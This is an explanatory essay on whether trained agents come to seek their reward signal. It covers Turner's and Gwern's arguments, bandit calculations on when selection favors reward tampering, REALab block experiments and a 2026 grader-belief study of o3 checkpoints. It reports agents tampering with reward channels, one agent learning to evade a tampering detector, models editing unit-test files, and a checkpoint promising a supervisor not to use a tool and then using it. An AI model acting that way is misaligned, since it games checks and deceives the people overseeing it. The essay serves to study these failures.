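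Shah and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent's observed reward conflicted with other evidence. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. It earned a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it received its past reward as an observation. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and accumulated more and more negative reward. An agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

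This agent could see the negative rewards but did not act on them, so it was plainly not trying to maximize the reward reading, and it made little use of the reading as evidence either. Receiving the selection signal as an input is therefore not enough to make an agent pursue it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that it even repeated a wrong path after the bot had left. The researchers were not surprised, because all the experts in training had been nearly perfect, so an agent that followed them had little to gain from the reward reading. They suggested training with a wider range of experts, including some with different goals.

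The side-channel experiment is useful only on a task that sometimes requires the reward reading and provides other evidence the rest of the time. An agent that can do its task without the reading may never learn to use it, and altering the reading then won't change its behavior. If the agent depends on the reading completely, as on the example bandit, altering it misleads every kind of agent, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

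### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward usually will not want reward, contrary to what many people have assumed. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably take reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. The switch offers roughly this choice. He limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights to make rewarded actions more likely and do not build a model of the environment.

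In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. During this task, the robot's network is mostly processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens its responses to these things. The update would strengthen computations about reward only if the network already performed them and they influenced its actions. Turner sees no more reason to expect such computations early in training than to expect computations about the color of the walls.

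If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, Turner argues, it will already care about putting trash away. It can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press and make it care less about putting trash away, so it decides not to press. He thinks this is also why most people don't take up addictive drugs, even though they know how rewarding the drugs would be.

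He also considers the argument that training selects for agents that get high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. He replies that evolution selected for inclusive fitness and did not produce fitness optimizers, so the inference is not valid in general. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as the color red in the maze with red doors.

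Another experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates this last point. An agent collects apples for reward and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which bring no reward but protect it. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, then tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Shields had been useful throughout training, so the agent had come to value them even when they no longer were. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake, because it had experienced periods without monsters during training.

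Turner shows that training on reward does not by itself make an agent want reward. His argument is most convincing for agents without a reward input, whose goals have to refer to things they can perceive, and much weaker for a memory-based meta-learner. His question about the walls has a good answer for the meta-learner, because the reward reading helps predict which arm will yield reward and the color of the walls does not. The outer loop therefore favors computations that use the reading.

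A meta-learner also lacks a steady substitute for reward, such as the trash. The rewarded arm changes from trial to trial, and the reward reading is the only part of the input that consistently accompanies success. Turner partly anticipated this when he wrote that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because every task would reinforce it, while each task-specific habit would be useful only in its own context. But he added that such training still selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

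His explanation of why the robot leaves the button alone also depends on continuing weight updates. If the designers have frozen the weights, pressing the button cannot change what the robot cares about, so it loses this reason not to press. (Turner has since become less confident about part of his case, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.)

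The remark about evolution is a valid existence proof, but a weak basis for forecasts about agents that can observe the quantity they are selected for.

### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's conclusion can fail even for the methods Turner had in mind. A policy-gradient method may have no model of the environment and no aim of its own, but the network it trains can contain a learning algorithm that has both. In his example, a bandit's arms swap after training, and a recurrent network that sees its rewards switches arms even though its weights are frozen. Gwern says the inner algorithm treats reward as its target even though the outer algorithm does not.

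He points out that evolution also supports this. Natural selection cannot plan, but it produced people who plan many moves ahead to win a game of Go, so agents need not share the properties of the outer loop that created them.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) make a related proposal about the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In their account, dopamine, a chemical messenger that signals reward, drives learning that slowly adjusts the connections between cells in the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that this learning produces a second, more efficient learning algorithm, which runs on the cells' activity rather than on changes in their connections.

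Gwern is right that we can't infer a trained agent's aims from the simplicity of its training method. We therefore can't claim in general that policy-gradient training produces memory-based meta-learners that don't optimize reward. But his bandit example doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Such an optimizer would choose reward over completing the task, and a bandit has no task apart from the reward. An agent that uses the reward input as evidence about which arm is best and an agent that aims to maximize that input would both change arms after a few failures.

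Gwern notes that a much simpler rule could replace the recurrent network on this problem. The rule adds up recent rewards, stays with the same arm if the total is high enough, and otherwise switches. A network that had learned this rule would look just as responsive to reward, though the rule contains no plan and no representation of what a reward is. So the two writers disagree less than they seem to. Gwern is mainly concerned with whether an agent can adjust its behavior to get more reward, and the example bandit clearly shows that it can. Turner's main concern is whether an agent would prefer the reward to the thing it was a reward for, which can't be determined from this example.

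### Would hiding the reward help?

A commenter on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* objected to the phrase "RL agent" because some people use it for any agent trained by reinforcement learning and others for an agent that tries to maximize reward. The commenter suggested separate terms, "RL-trained agent" and "reward-maximizer". As an example, the commenter conjectured that an RL-trained agent is less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it has no direct access to its rewards during training.

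The conjecture is plausible for simple agents. A network with no reward input would have to build a concept of reward from its other observations before it could pursue reward, which is much less direct than learning a goal about doors or apples. However, agents can sometimes infer their rewards, and a capable agent could learn about its training from other sources. The sphere-visiting agent shows that access to the reward does not guarantee reward-seeking. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without the reward input and then offer both versions something like the switch. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

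Hubinger and colleagues had a different reason for advising designers to limit a system's access to information about its objective. They were worried about the strategist, which cannot pretend to pursue an objective it knows nothing about. But an agent can still get this information in other ways if designers remove the reward input. Weight updates may build in knowledge of the objective piece by piece, since each piece improves the score. An agent that forecasts technology stocks may need data on current AI, and could learn about its own situation from them. Hubinger and colleagues add that a very advanced agent might reason about why it keeps getting these particular tasks, or notice that it seems well designed for some purpose.

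Following this advice would deprive a memory-based meta-learner of the reward input it uses to adapt. Showing the agent only its first reward would keep most of the benefit on the example bandit, but that reward reading could still become the agent's goal.

Hubinger's idea of passing the reward through a random function is a possible compromise. Suppose the display shows 0.1 after a payment and 0.7 after a failure. The agent can still learn which arm is better. If it wanted high readings, it would pull the wrong arm, and training would correct this. But it could come to want the number 0.1 instead, and that goal is about as simple as the one the designers wanted to avoid.

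Hiding the reward can also make mistakes harder to correct. An agent without access has to rely on whatever goal the weight updates gave it, and as with the shields, that goal may have matched the reward only in training. Shah and colleagues describe a correction that depends on seeing the reward. They would have liked the sphere-visiting agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the negative reward at the first wrong sphere, and then explore to find the right order by itself.

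## When selection favors tampering with the reward signal

The switch in the marble test changes only what the agent sees, so pressing it lowers the reward that the outer loop counts, and training teaches the agent to leave it alone. If the switch also changed the counted reward, training would teach the agent to press it. Whether selection favors tampering therefore depends on where the agent interferes with the reward's path.

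### The path of a reward

The cleaning robot that learned to cover its camera illustrates each step from the state of the world to the reward. The state here is the dirt on the floor. The camera captures part of that state in an image, and the reward function, a program, converts the image into a number. The outer loop adds this number to the robot's total as counted reward. If the robot has a reward input, it also receives a copy of the number, which is the observed reward.

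| What the robot does | Part of the path | Counted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | World state | Rises | Rises |
| Covers the lens | Input to the reward function | Rises | Rises |
| Rewrites the program so that it always gives 1 | Reward function | Rises | Rises |
| Changes its total in the training log | Counted reward | Rises | No change |
| Sets its own reward input to 1 | Agent's copy | Falls, if the robot needed the information | Rises |

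Only the counted total affects the weight update, so training strengthens the habit of covering the lens in the same way as the habit of cleaning the floor. It doesn't strengthen the habit of setting the reward input to 1, and it weakens that habit if the robot cleans worse without accurate readings.

A robot can also raise its reward without touching any of this machinery. If a badly written reward function adds reward for every gram of dust collected, the robot could tip the dust out and collect it again. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this gaming and treat it as a separate problem from tampering.

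They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A partly real example of the first comes from Super Mario. In some versions, a bug lets a player run any code from inside the game by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. Their example of the second is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

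Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that maximizes the reward it observes, and they do not distinguish that reward from the one an outer loop counts. The distinction makes no difference for many systems, but it matters for selection because one reward can rise while the other falls.

### A switch on the example bandit

Suppose the example bandit offers this switch as a third action on every pull. As before, pressing it uses up one pull and fixes the reading at 1 afterwards. In one version the switch changes only the agent's copy of the reward, and in the other it also changes the counted reward. The table shows the averages over ten pulls for an agent that presses the switch on its first pull.

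| | Counted reward | Observed reward | What the arms really paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 7.21 | 7.21 | 7.21 |
| Switch changes the agent's copy | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Switch changes both | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The designers get the same poor result from both switches, because the agent guesses for nine pulls in either case. But in an evolutionary outer loop where agents leave copies in proportion to their counted reward, agents that press the first kind of switch fall from half of the population to below 1% within ten generations, while agents that press the second kind grow from 1% to 99% in about 42 generations.

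The first switch is not worth pressing even on the last pull, because the agent gives up the 0.79 it could have expected from that pull.

The second switch increases total reward only if enough pulls remain to make up for the lost one. In a trial of two pulls, tampering earns 1 and honest play earns 1.18. With three pulls, tampering earns 2 and honest play earns 1.86, so selection favors tampering in trials of three or more pulls. The discount factor γ matters for the same reason. In the ten-pull trial, an outer loop that discounts later rewards favors honest play if γ is below about 0.63.

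Selection favors tampering even when the agent has no reward input. Such an agent gets a total reward of 9 if it presses the second switch first and 5.0 if it doesn't. The weight update, or the death of agents with lower totals, is enough to instill the habit without the agent ever observing a reward. It gains more from tampering than an agent that observes its reward (4 instead of 1.79), because it does worse at the task when it doesn't tamper.

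If training never includes a switch, selection cannot separate the reading maximizer from the evidence reader. How either agent behaves when a switch appears later depends on how its training generalizes.

### Tampering by agents that see no score

Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures often find that evolution exploits the way they measure success. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their first-hand accounts, which were rarely published because researchers usually responded to a strange result by fixing the bug and starting again. In these accounts, evolving programs subverted the researchers' intentions and exposed unnoticed bugs in their code. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), a blog post about the collection, repeats its comparison of evolution to a genie who grants wishes literally.

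Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their ancestors. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stopped copying there. After Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then copy faster in the real environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment.

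No organism received its copying rate or test result as input. Selection favored organisms that happened to get past the test only because they left more copies.

When an outer loop selects among learners, they can pick up unwanted strategies in a similar way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous action. The learner's reward at each step is as follows.

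| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next one. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner's own updates ignored the later loss, and they wanted it to defect. Such a learner is useful, for example, as a news recommender that predicts what people will click today without trying to change what they will click tomorrow. The policy had no inputs and consisted of a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting.

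On their own, these learners defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel (here 10, 100 or 1,000) and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often cooperated more than they defected. The reward and the inner learning rule had not changed, but a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, so the outer loop tended to copy the cooperators.

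To test whether this particular outer loop was responsible, the researchers replaced it with one that adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over an interval. The learners cooperated again, but only if the interval was longer than one step. Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning agent with the same discount factor cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers chose starting conditions that made this possible. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −1/2.

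Cooperating in this game changes the situation the reward depends on but not how the reward is scored, so it is not tampering. But the incentive has the same form as in the bandit. There, a learner with a discount factor of 0 would not learn to press the switch, since pressing it gives no immediate reward and pulling an arm gives 0.5 or more on average. An outer loop that ranked such learners by their ten-pull totals would favor any that pressed it anyway.

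Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing an article makes users more interested in its topic and drives away those who dislike it. They compared 20 learners with and without the outer loop over 20 trials. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. The extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, so tests on weaker learners may miss the problem.

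Their remedy is to move each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. A learner's cooperation then benefits the next learner to arrive, so it no longer helps the first learner outrank its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without the outer loop, although cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. The remedy did not help with the news recommender, because the copies soon contained different users and required different predictions.

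### What seeing the reward adds

A blind agent can learn to tamper only if the same action works across trials. Suppose the bandit has two switches. One fixes both the counted and the observed reward at 1, and the other fixes both at 0. The switches swap roles at random between trials. If the agent presses both, the later press takes effect.

An agent without a reward input can only guess. If it presses a switch on the first pull, it gets 9 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 4.5, so it does better to ignore the switches and earn 5.0.

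An agent that sees its reward can press one switch, pull an arm and look at the reading. If the reading is 1, the agent has found the right switch and ends with 9. If the reading is 0, it presses the other switch and ends with 7. It averages 8.0, compared with 7.21 for playing without tampering. In this example, selection favors tampering only in the agent that observes its reward.

Training on many such trials could also produce a more general habit of trying unfamiliar controls and continuing to use whatever raises the reading. After its designers freeze the weights, an agent with this habit might find a switch that never existed in training. Since the outer loop is no longer running, even using a switch that changes only the agent's copy of the reward would not be selected against. A blind agent could respond to a new switch only if it noticed the effects in some other way or already understood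 what the switch did.

This can happen without the agent wanting high readings. If an agent uses reward as evidence about which arm is best and does not understand the switch, a control followed only by 1s will look like an excellent arm. But an agent learns to try things and watch the reward only if doing so was useful in training. The sphere-visiting agent that followed a bad guide, for example, had a reward input but hardly used it.

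### Agents that plan for a high reading

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an early formal analysis that leaves out selection and starts with an agent that already maximizes something. The agent is an ideal planner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Its environment contains a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets the agent modify its own inputs. The box starts with a program that leaves those inputs unchanged. Each action consists of a move in the world and a program for the box, which runs the program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent.

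If the agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, it will program the box to show 1 at every step. It may be unsure that the box exists, so let P be its probability that it does and r̄ the reward it expects per step without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, because the reward is 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth less than P r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a reward of 1 in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

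P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.72 per step from honest work, about as much as on the example bandit, will use the box by the time P reaches 0.78. An agent that expects more from honest work has to be more certain before it uses the box.

Ring and Orseau also examine agents with other goals. An agent that wants observations showing it has achieved some goal will use the box to produce them. An agent that wants to predict its inputs will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns little about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

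They then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a special case where the only alternative is a program that makes the box show 0, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and only a change to its code could lower it.

Ring and Orseau analyze the reading maximizer but do not predict that training will produce one. The delusion box changes only the agent's copy of the reward. If a box were available during training and the outer loop counted the reward from the world outside the box, selection would remove reading maximizers.

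Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption about what the agent optimizes, but they ask which parts of the reward process it has a reason to influence. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Changing the reward function can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from an action through the reward function to a later reward, and even then it may not be one.

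Their running example is a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In one version, two numbers in the grid set the actual reward per diamond and per rock. The agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The numbers are wrong at first, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. They change to the intended values if the agent walks over a tile that represents the user.

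A standard agent that plans well will set both numbers to +1 and then collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to tamper with that function later. But if the agent expects its future self to follow the future reward function, it has a reason to preserve the current one. It therefore avoids the user, who would change the function, and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function will always govern its actions, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

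Another remedy is to build an agent that treats what the user provides as evidence about the intended reward. This agent visits the user as soon as possible, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it may go too far to get information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

In another version of the grid, the agent tampers with its view. It sees only four squares, and its reward is computed from the same four. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like taping a picture of one to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest measured reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

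Because the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens also blinds itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to tamper, which is stronger if the two have separate sensors. So observing what the reward function observes can discourage tampering. The bandit switch is an exception, because the agent has no more use for information once the switch has fixed the counted reward at 1.

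Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that remembers taping pictures to the lens still believes that the goal area is empty, so the pictures don't increase its reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but says that agents with bad models have more basic problems, such as misjudging what their actions will do.

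These designs change what the agent optimizes and assume that designers can install the objective they choose. Everitt and colleagues say they do not address what Hubinger and colleagues call inner alignment, which is whether training gives the agent the intended goal. If the outer loop uses a reward that the agent can corrupt, the weight updates still favor tampering.

### A reward made of movable blocks

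*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world where an agent can tamper with its reward signal. In most simulators, no action can affect the channel that delivers the reward. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the reward, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the reading only until the next step, when the program that writes the reward puts that block back in its place. Moving the other corrupts all later readings.

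Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents there on an apple-collecting task. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The researchers classified an episode as tampering if the number written to the blocks and the number read from them ever differed by more than 10. The return in the table counts only real apples.

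| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. This produced reward readings roughly 300 times as large as normal returns. The agent with a secure reward also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain, so some of the measured tampering is accidental. The results are averages of only two training runs per agent, and the tampering rate varied by about 20% across three standard agents.

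This is the case of the second switch, where tampering changes the counted reward, and the agent behaved as the bandit arithmetic predicts. The agent both observed the reading and learned from it, and Uesato and colleagues did not compare it with an agent whose policy could not see the reading. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how much seeing the reward mattered.

Penalizing the tampering did not stop it. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network found signs of it, and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. When they tried this detector on a separate tampering agent, it flagged every episode in which that agent tampered. But when they trained an agent against the detector, the outer loop selected for evading it, as selection had with Ofria's test. The agent eventually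 learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The approval agents learn from a supervisor's opinion of each action. That opinion already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agents can use a discount factor of 0. Because they gave no weight to future feedback, they had no reason to seek out a block. They mostly collected apples and tampered only when their route took them close to a block.

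Decoupling removes the remaining incentive to tamper. At each step the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and it learns only from the approval. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for pulling an arm and 0 for pressing a switch, and pressing the switch adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. An ordinary approval agent gets 10 for pressing and 1 for pulling. If a decoupled agent presses with probability p, the switch adds an average of 10p to the feedback for either action. Average feedback is 1 + 10p for pulling and 10p for pressing, so pulling still gets 1 more.

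Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for tampering that adds the same amount to the feedback whatever action the agent asked about. The proof does not cover a switch that fixes the feedback at 1, because the feedback would then contain no information about which action is better. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) found that traditional methods do badly with corrupt rewards, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor that can judge the long-term effects of an action. In REALab, that supervisor was a network trained on the secure reward, and designers of a real system would not have such a reward.

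### Rats, drugs and fitness

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted to pressing a button that delivered the current, and even forgot to eat and sleep. People with electrodes implanted in their brains as treatment have shown similar effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest that pleasurable drugs also raise the brain's reward directly.

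These are cases of tampering with an inner reward, not with the selection signal. A rat that neglects food for the button raises the signal its brain learns from and lowers its fitness. It resembles an agent that presses the first switch, observes 9 and earns 4.5. If buttons and electrodes had been common in the wild for thousands of generations, rats that ignored them would have left more offspring. Rats have not undergone that selection, so their behavior is weak evidence of how animals would evolve to respond to a familiar opportunity of this kind.

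Ring and Orseau compare using their delusion box to drug use. Their reward-maximizing agent replaces only the reward in its input and can still perceive and reason about the world. The agents that seek goals or predictable inputs also have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think these agents are more like human drug users.

Animals cannot tamper with fitness itself, because natural selection does not use a reward function to measure it. An organism's descendants affect the gene pool directly. A cuckoo chick exploits the cues by which other birds recognize their young, but the cuckoo's gain in fitness is real. By contrast, a breeder who keeps only pale moths judges their color by eye, so he would also keep a moth that only looked pale under his lamp. If that trait were heritable, such moths would soon become common in his stock.

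## Language models that act on beliefs about their graders

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the outer loop uses the score as a reward to adjust the model's weights. The model usually can't see this reward, because the score isn't in the text it reads. In this respect the model resembles the blind agent on the example bandit, or an animal under natural selection.

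But a language model can read about graders. Before reinforcement learning, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about machine learning. Many of its tasks also contain hints about how its work will be graded, such as a folder of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). The model can therefore form a belief about what its grader rewards. If the example bandit came with a note naming the better arm, an agent that understood the note would earn 8.0 on average without observing any rewards, while an agent that learns from the rewards it observes earns 7.21.

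Language models have already learned what a grader is when reinforcement learning starts, so the weight updates can strengthen any use they make of that knowledge. Natural selection had no comparable belief about fitness to act on in ancestral humans.

### Changing a belief instead of a reading

Hubinger's side-channel experiment alters the observed reward, so it cannot work on a model that has no reward input. The nearest equivalent is to alter the model's beliefs about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward purely by habit is not reward-seeking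 in this sense.

The obvious way to study whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may suspect a test. When researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Another model's decision to side with users looked like loyalty, but the reason it gave was that it thought graders would reward that choice.

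Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. If it works, the model absorbs the claim as background knowledge. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a feature f of computer code that has an equally good alternative, ¬f. For example, a Python program can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or in a for-loop.
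2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader. The researchers used the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter less, a fictional EU law.
3. Generate documents about a world where the grader rewards f and the other authority wants ¬f, and a second set with these preferences swapped. Each authority gets about 4,600 documents. They describe only what it wants, never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behavior to imitate.
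4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses f.

The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

gap = R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

Here R is the share of answers that use f, G is the grader and D is the other authority. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the other authority.

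The opposing authority is necessary because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. A model that learns only that the grader likes list comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for that reason. In a similar case from early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about an EU law that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and it switched to list comprehensions.

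A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers also calculate the gap in log-odds. They replace each rate R with

logit R = ln [ R / (1 − R) ]

and subtract as before.

They first tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the intended authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points for list comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean toward the grader.

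### Checkpoints of o3

The researchers then studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that was part of making OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three code features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

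The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets.

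Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
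|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

In a transcript the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalled a document in which the leadership condemned broken commitments. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest answer. It then promised not to use the tool but used it.

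The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Before the experiment, then, the checkpoint behaved about as one would expect from a model that assumed completion was rewarded. The result also means that it could look very honest in any test where it believed the grader was checking for honesty.

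### Models trained to exploit their tests

A model can learn to cheat without thinking about graders, just as the cleaning robot learned to cover its camera. For instance, it might always mark difficult unit tests as "skip" because this once led to reward. To see whether models that cheat are also reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where any solution that passed the tests was rewarded, and both had learned to edit the test files.

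The table shows the gaps in the grader's favor, in percentage points, for list comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

| Model | Against users | Average against all three authorities |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | 83 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | 7 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests gives a model no reason to prefer one way of building a list over another. The larger gaps therefore suggest that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader about satisfying graders. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less strongly. But the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company, so the two models' gaps are hard to compare.

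### What the gap leaves open

A model that seeks its grader's approval as an end in itself would produce the same gap as one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave this distinction out of their definition. A test to separate the two would need a situation where approval no longer helps protect the other goal, for example because nobody can modify the model any more.

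Both sets of documents also had an unintended effect at the early checkpoint, where they lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level. The researchers suspect that thousands of documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning. The gap between the two copies partly corrects for this because both received documents about honesty, but the percentage for either condition alone is a poor estimate of how often the unmodified checkpoint breaks promises.

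The o3 results come from unreleased checkpoints of a single training run. OpenAI trained the model further, including on safety, before releasing it. But reward-seeking also appears in a released model, the original gpt-oss-120b, which had an average gap of 33 points.

Fine-tuning on documents makes a test harder to recognize, but future models may still recognize it. A model that noticed that its beliefs had been implanted could suppress the behavior that would reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model doubted the implanted beliefs and found no clear case. They had to adjust their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and models sometimes failed to recall the implanted claims in more complex tasks. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the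 method failed.

### Reasoning about the grader in words

The models' written reasoning gives independent evidence about the same o3 run. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story the task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by choosing a character's action using knowledge the character doesn't have.

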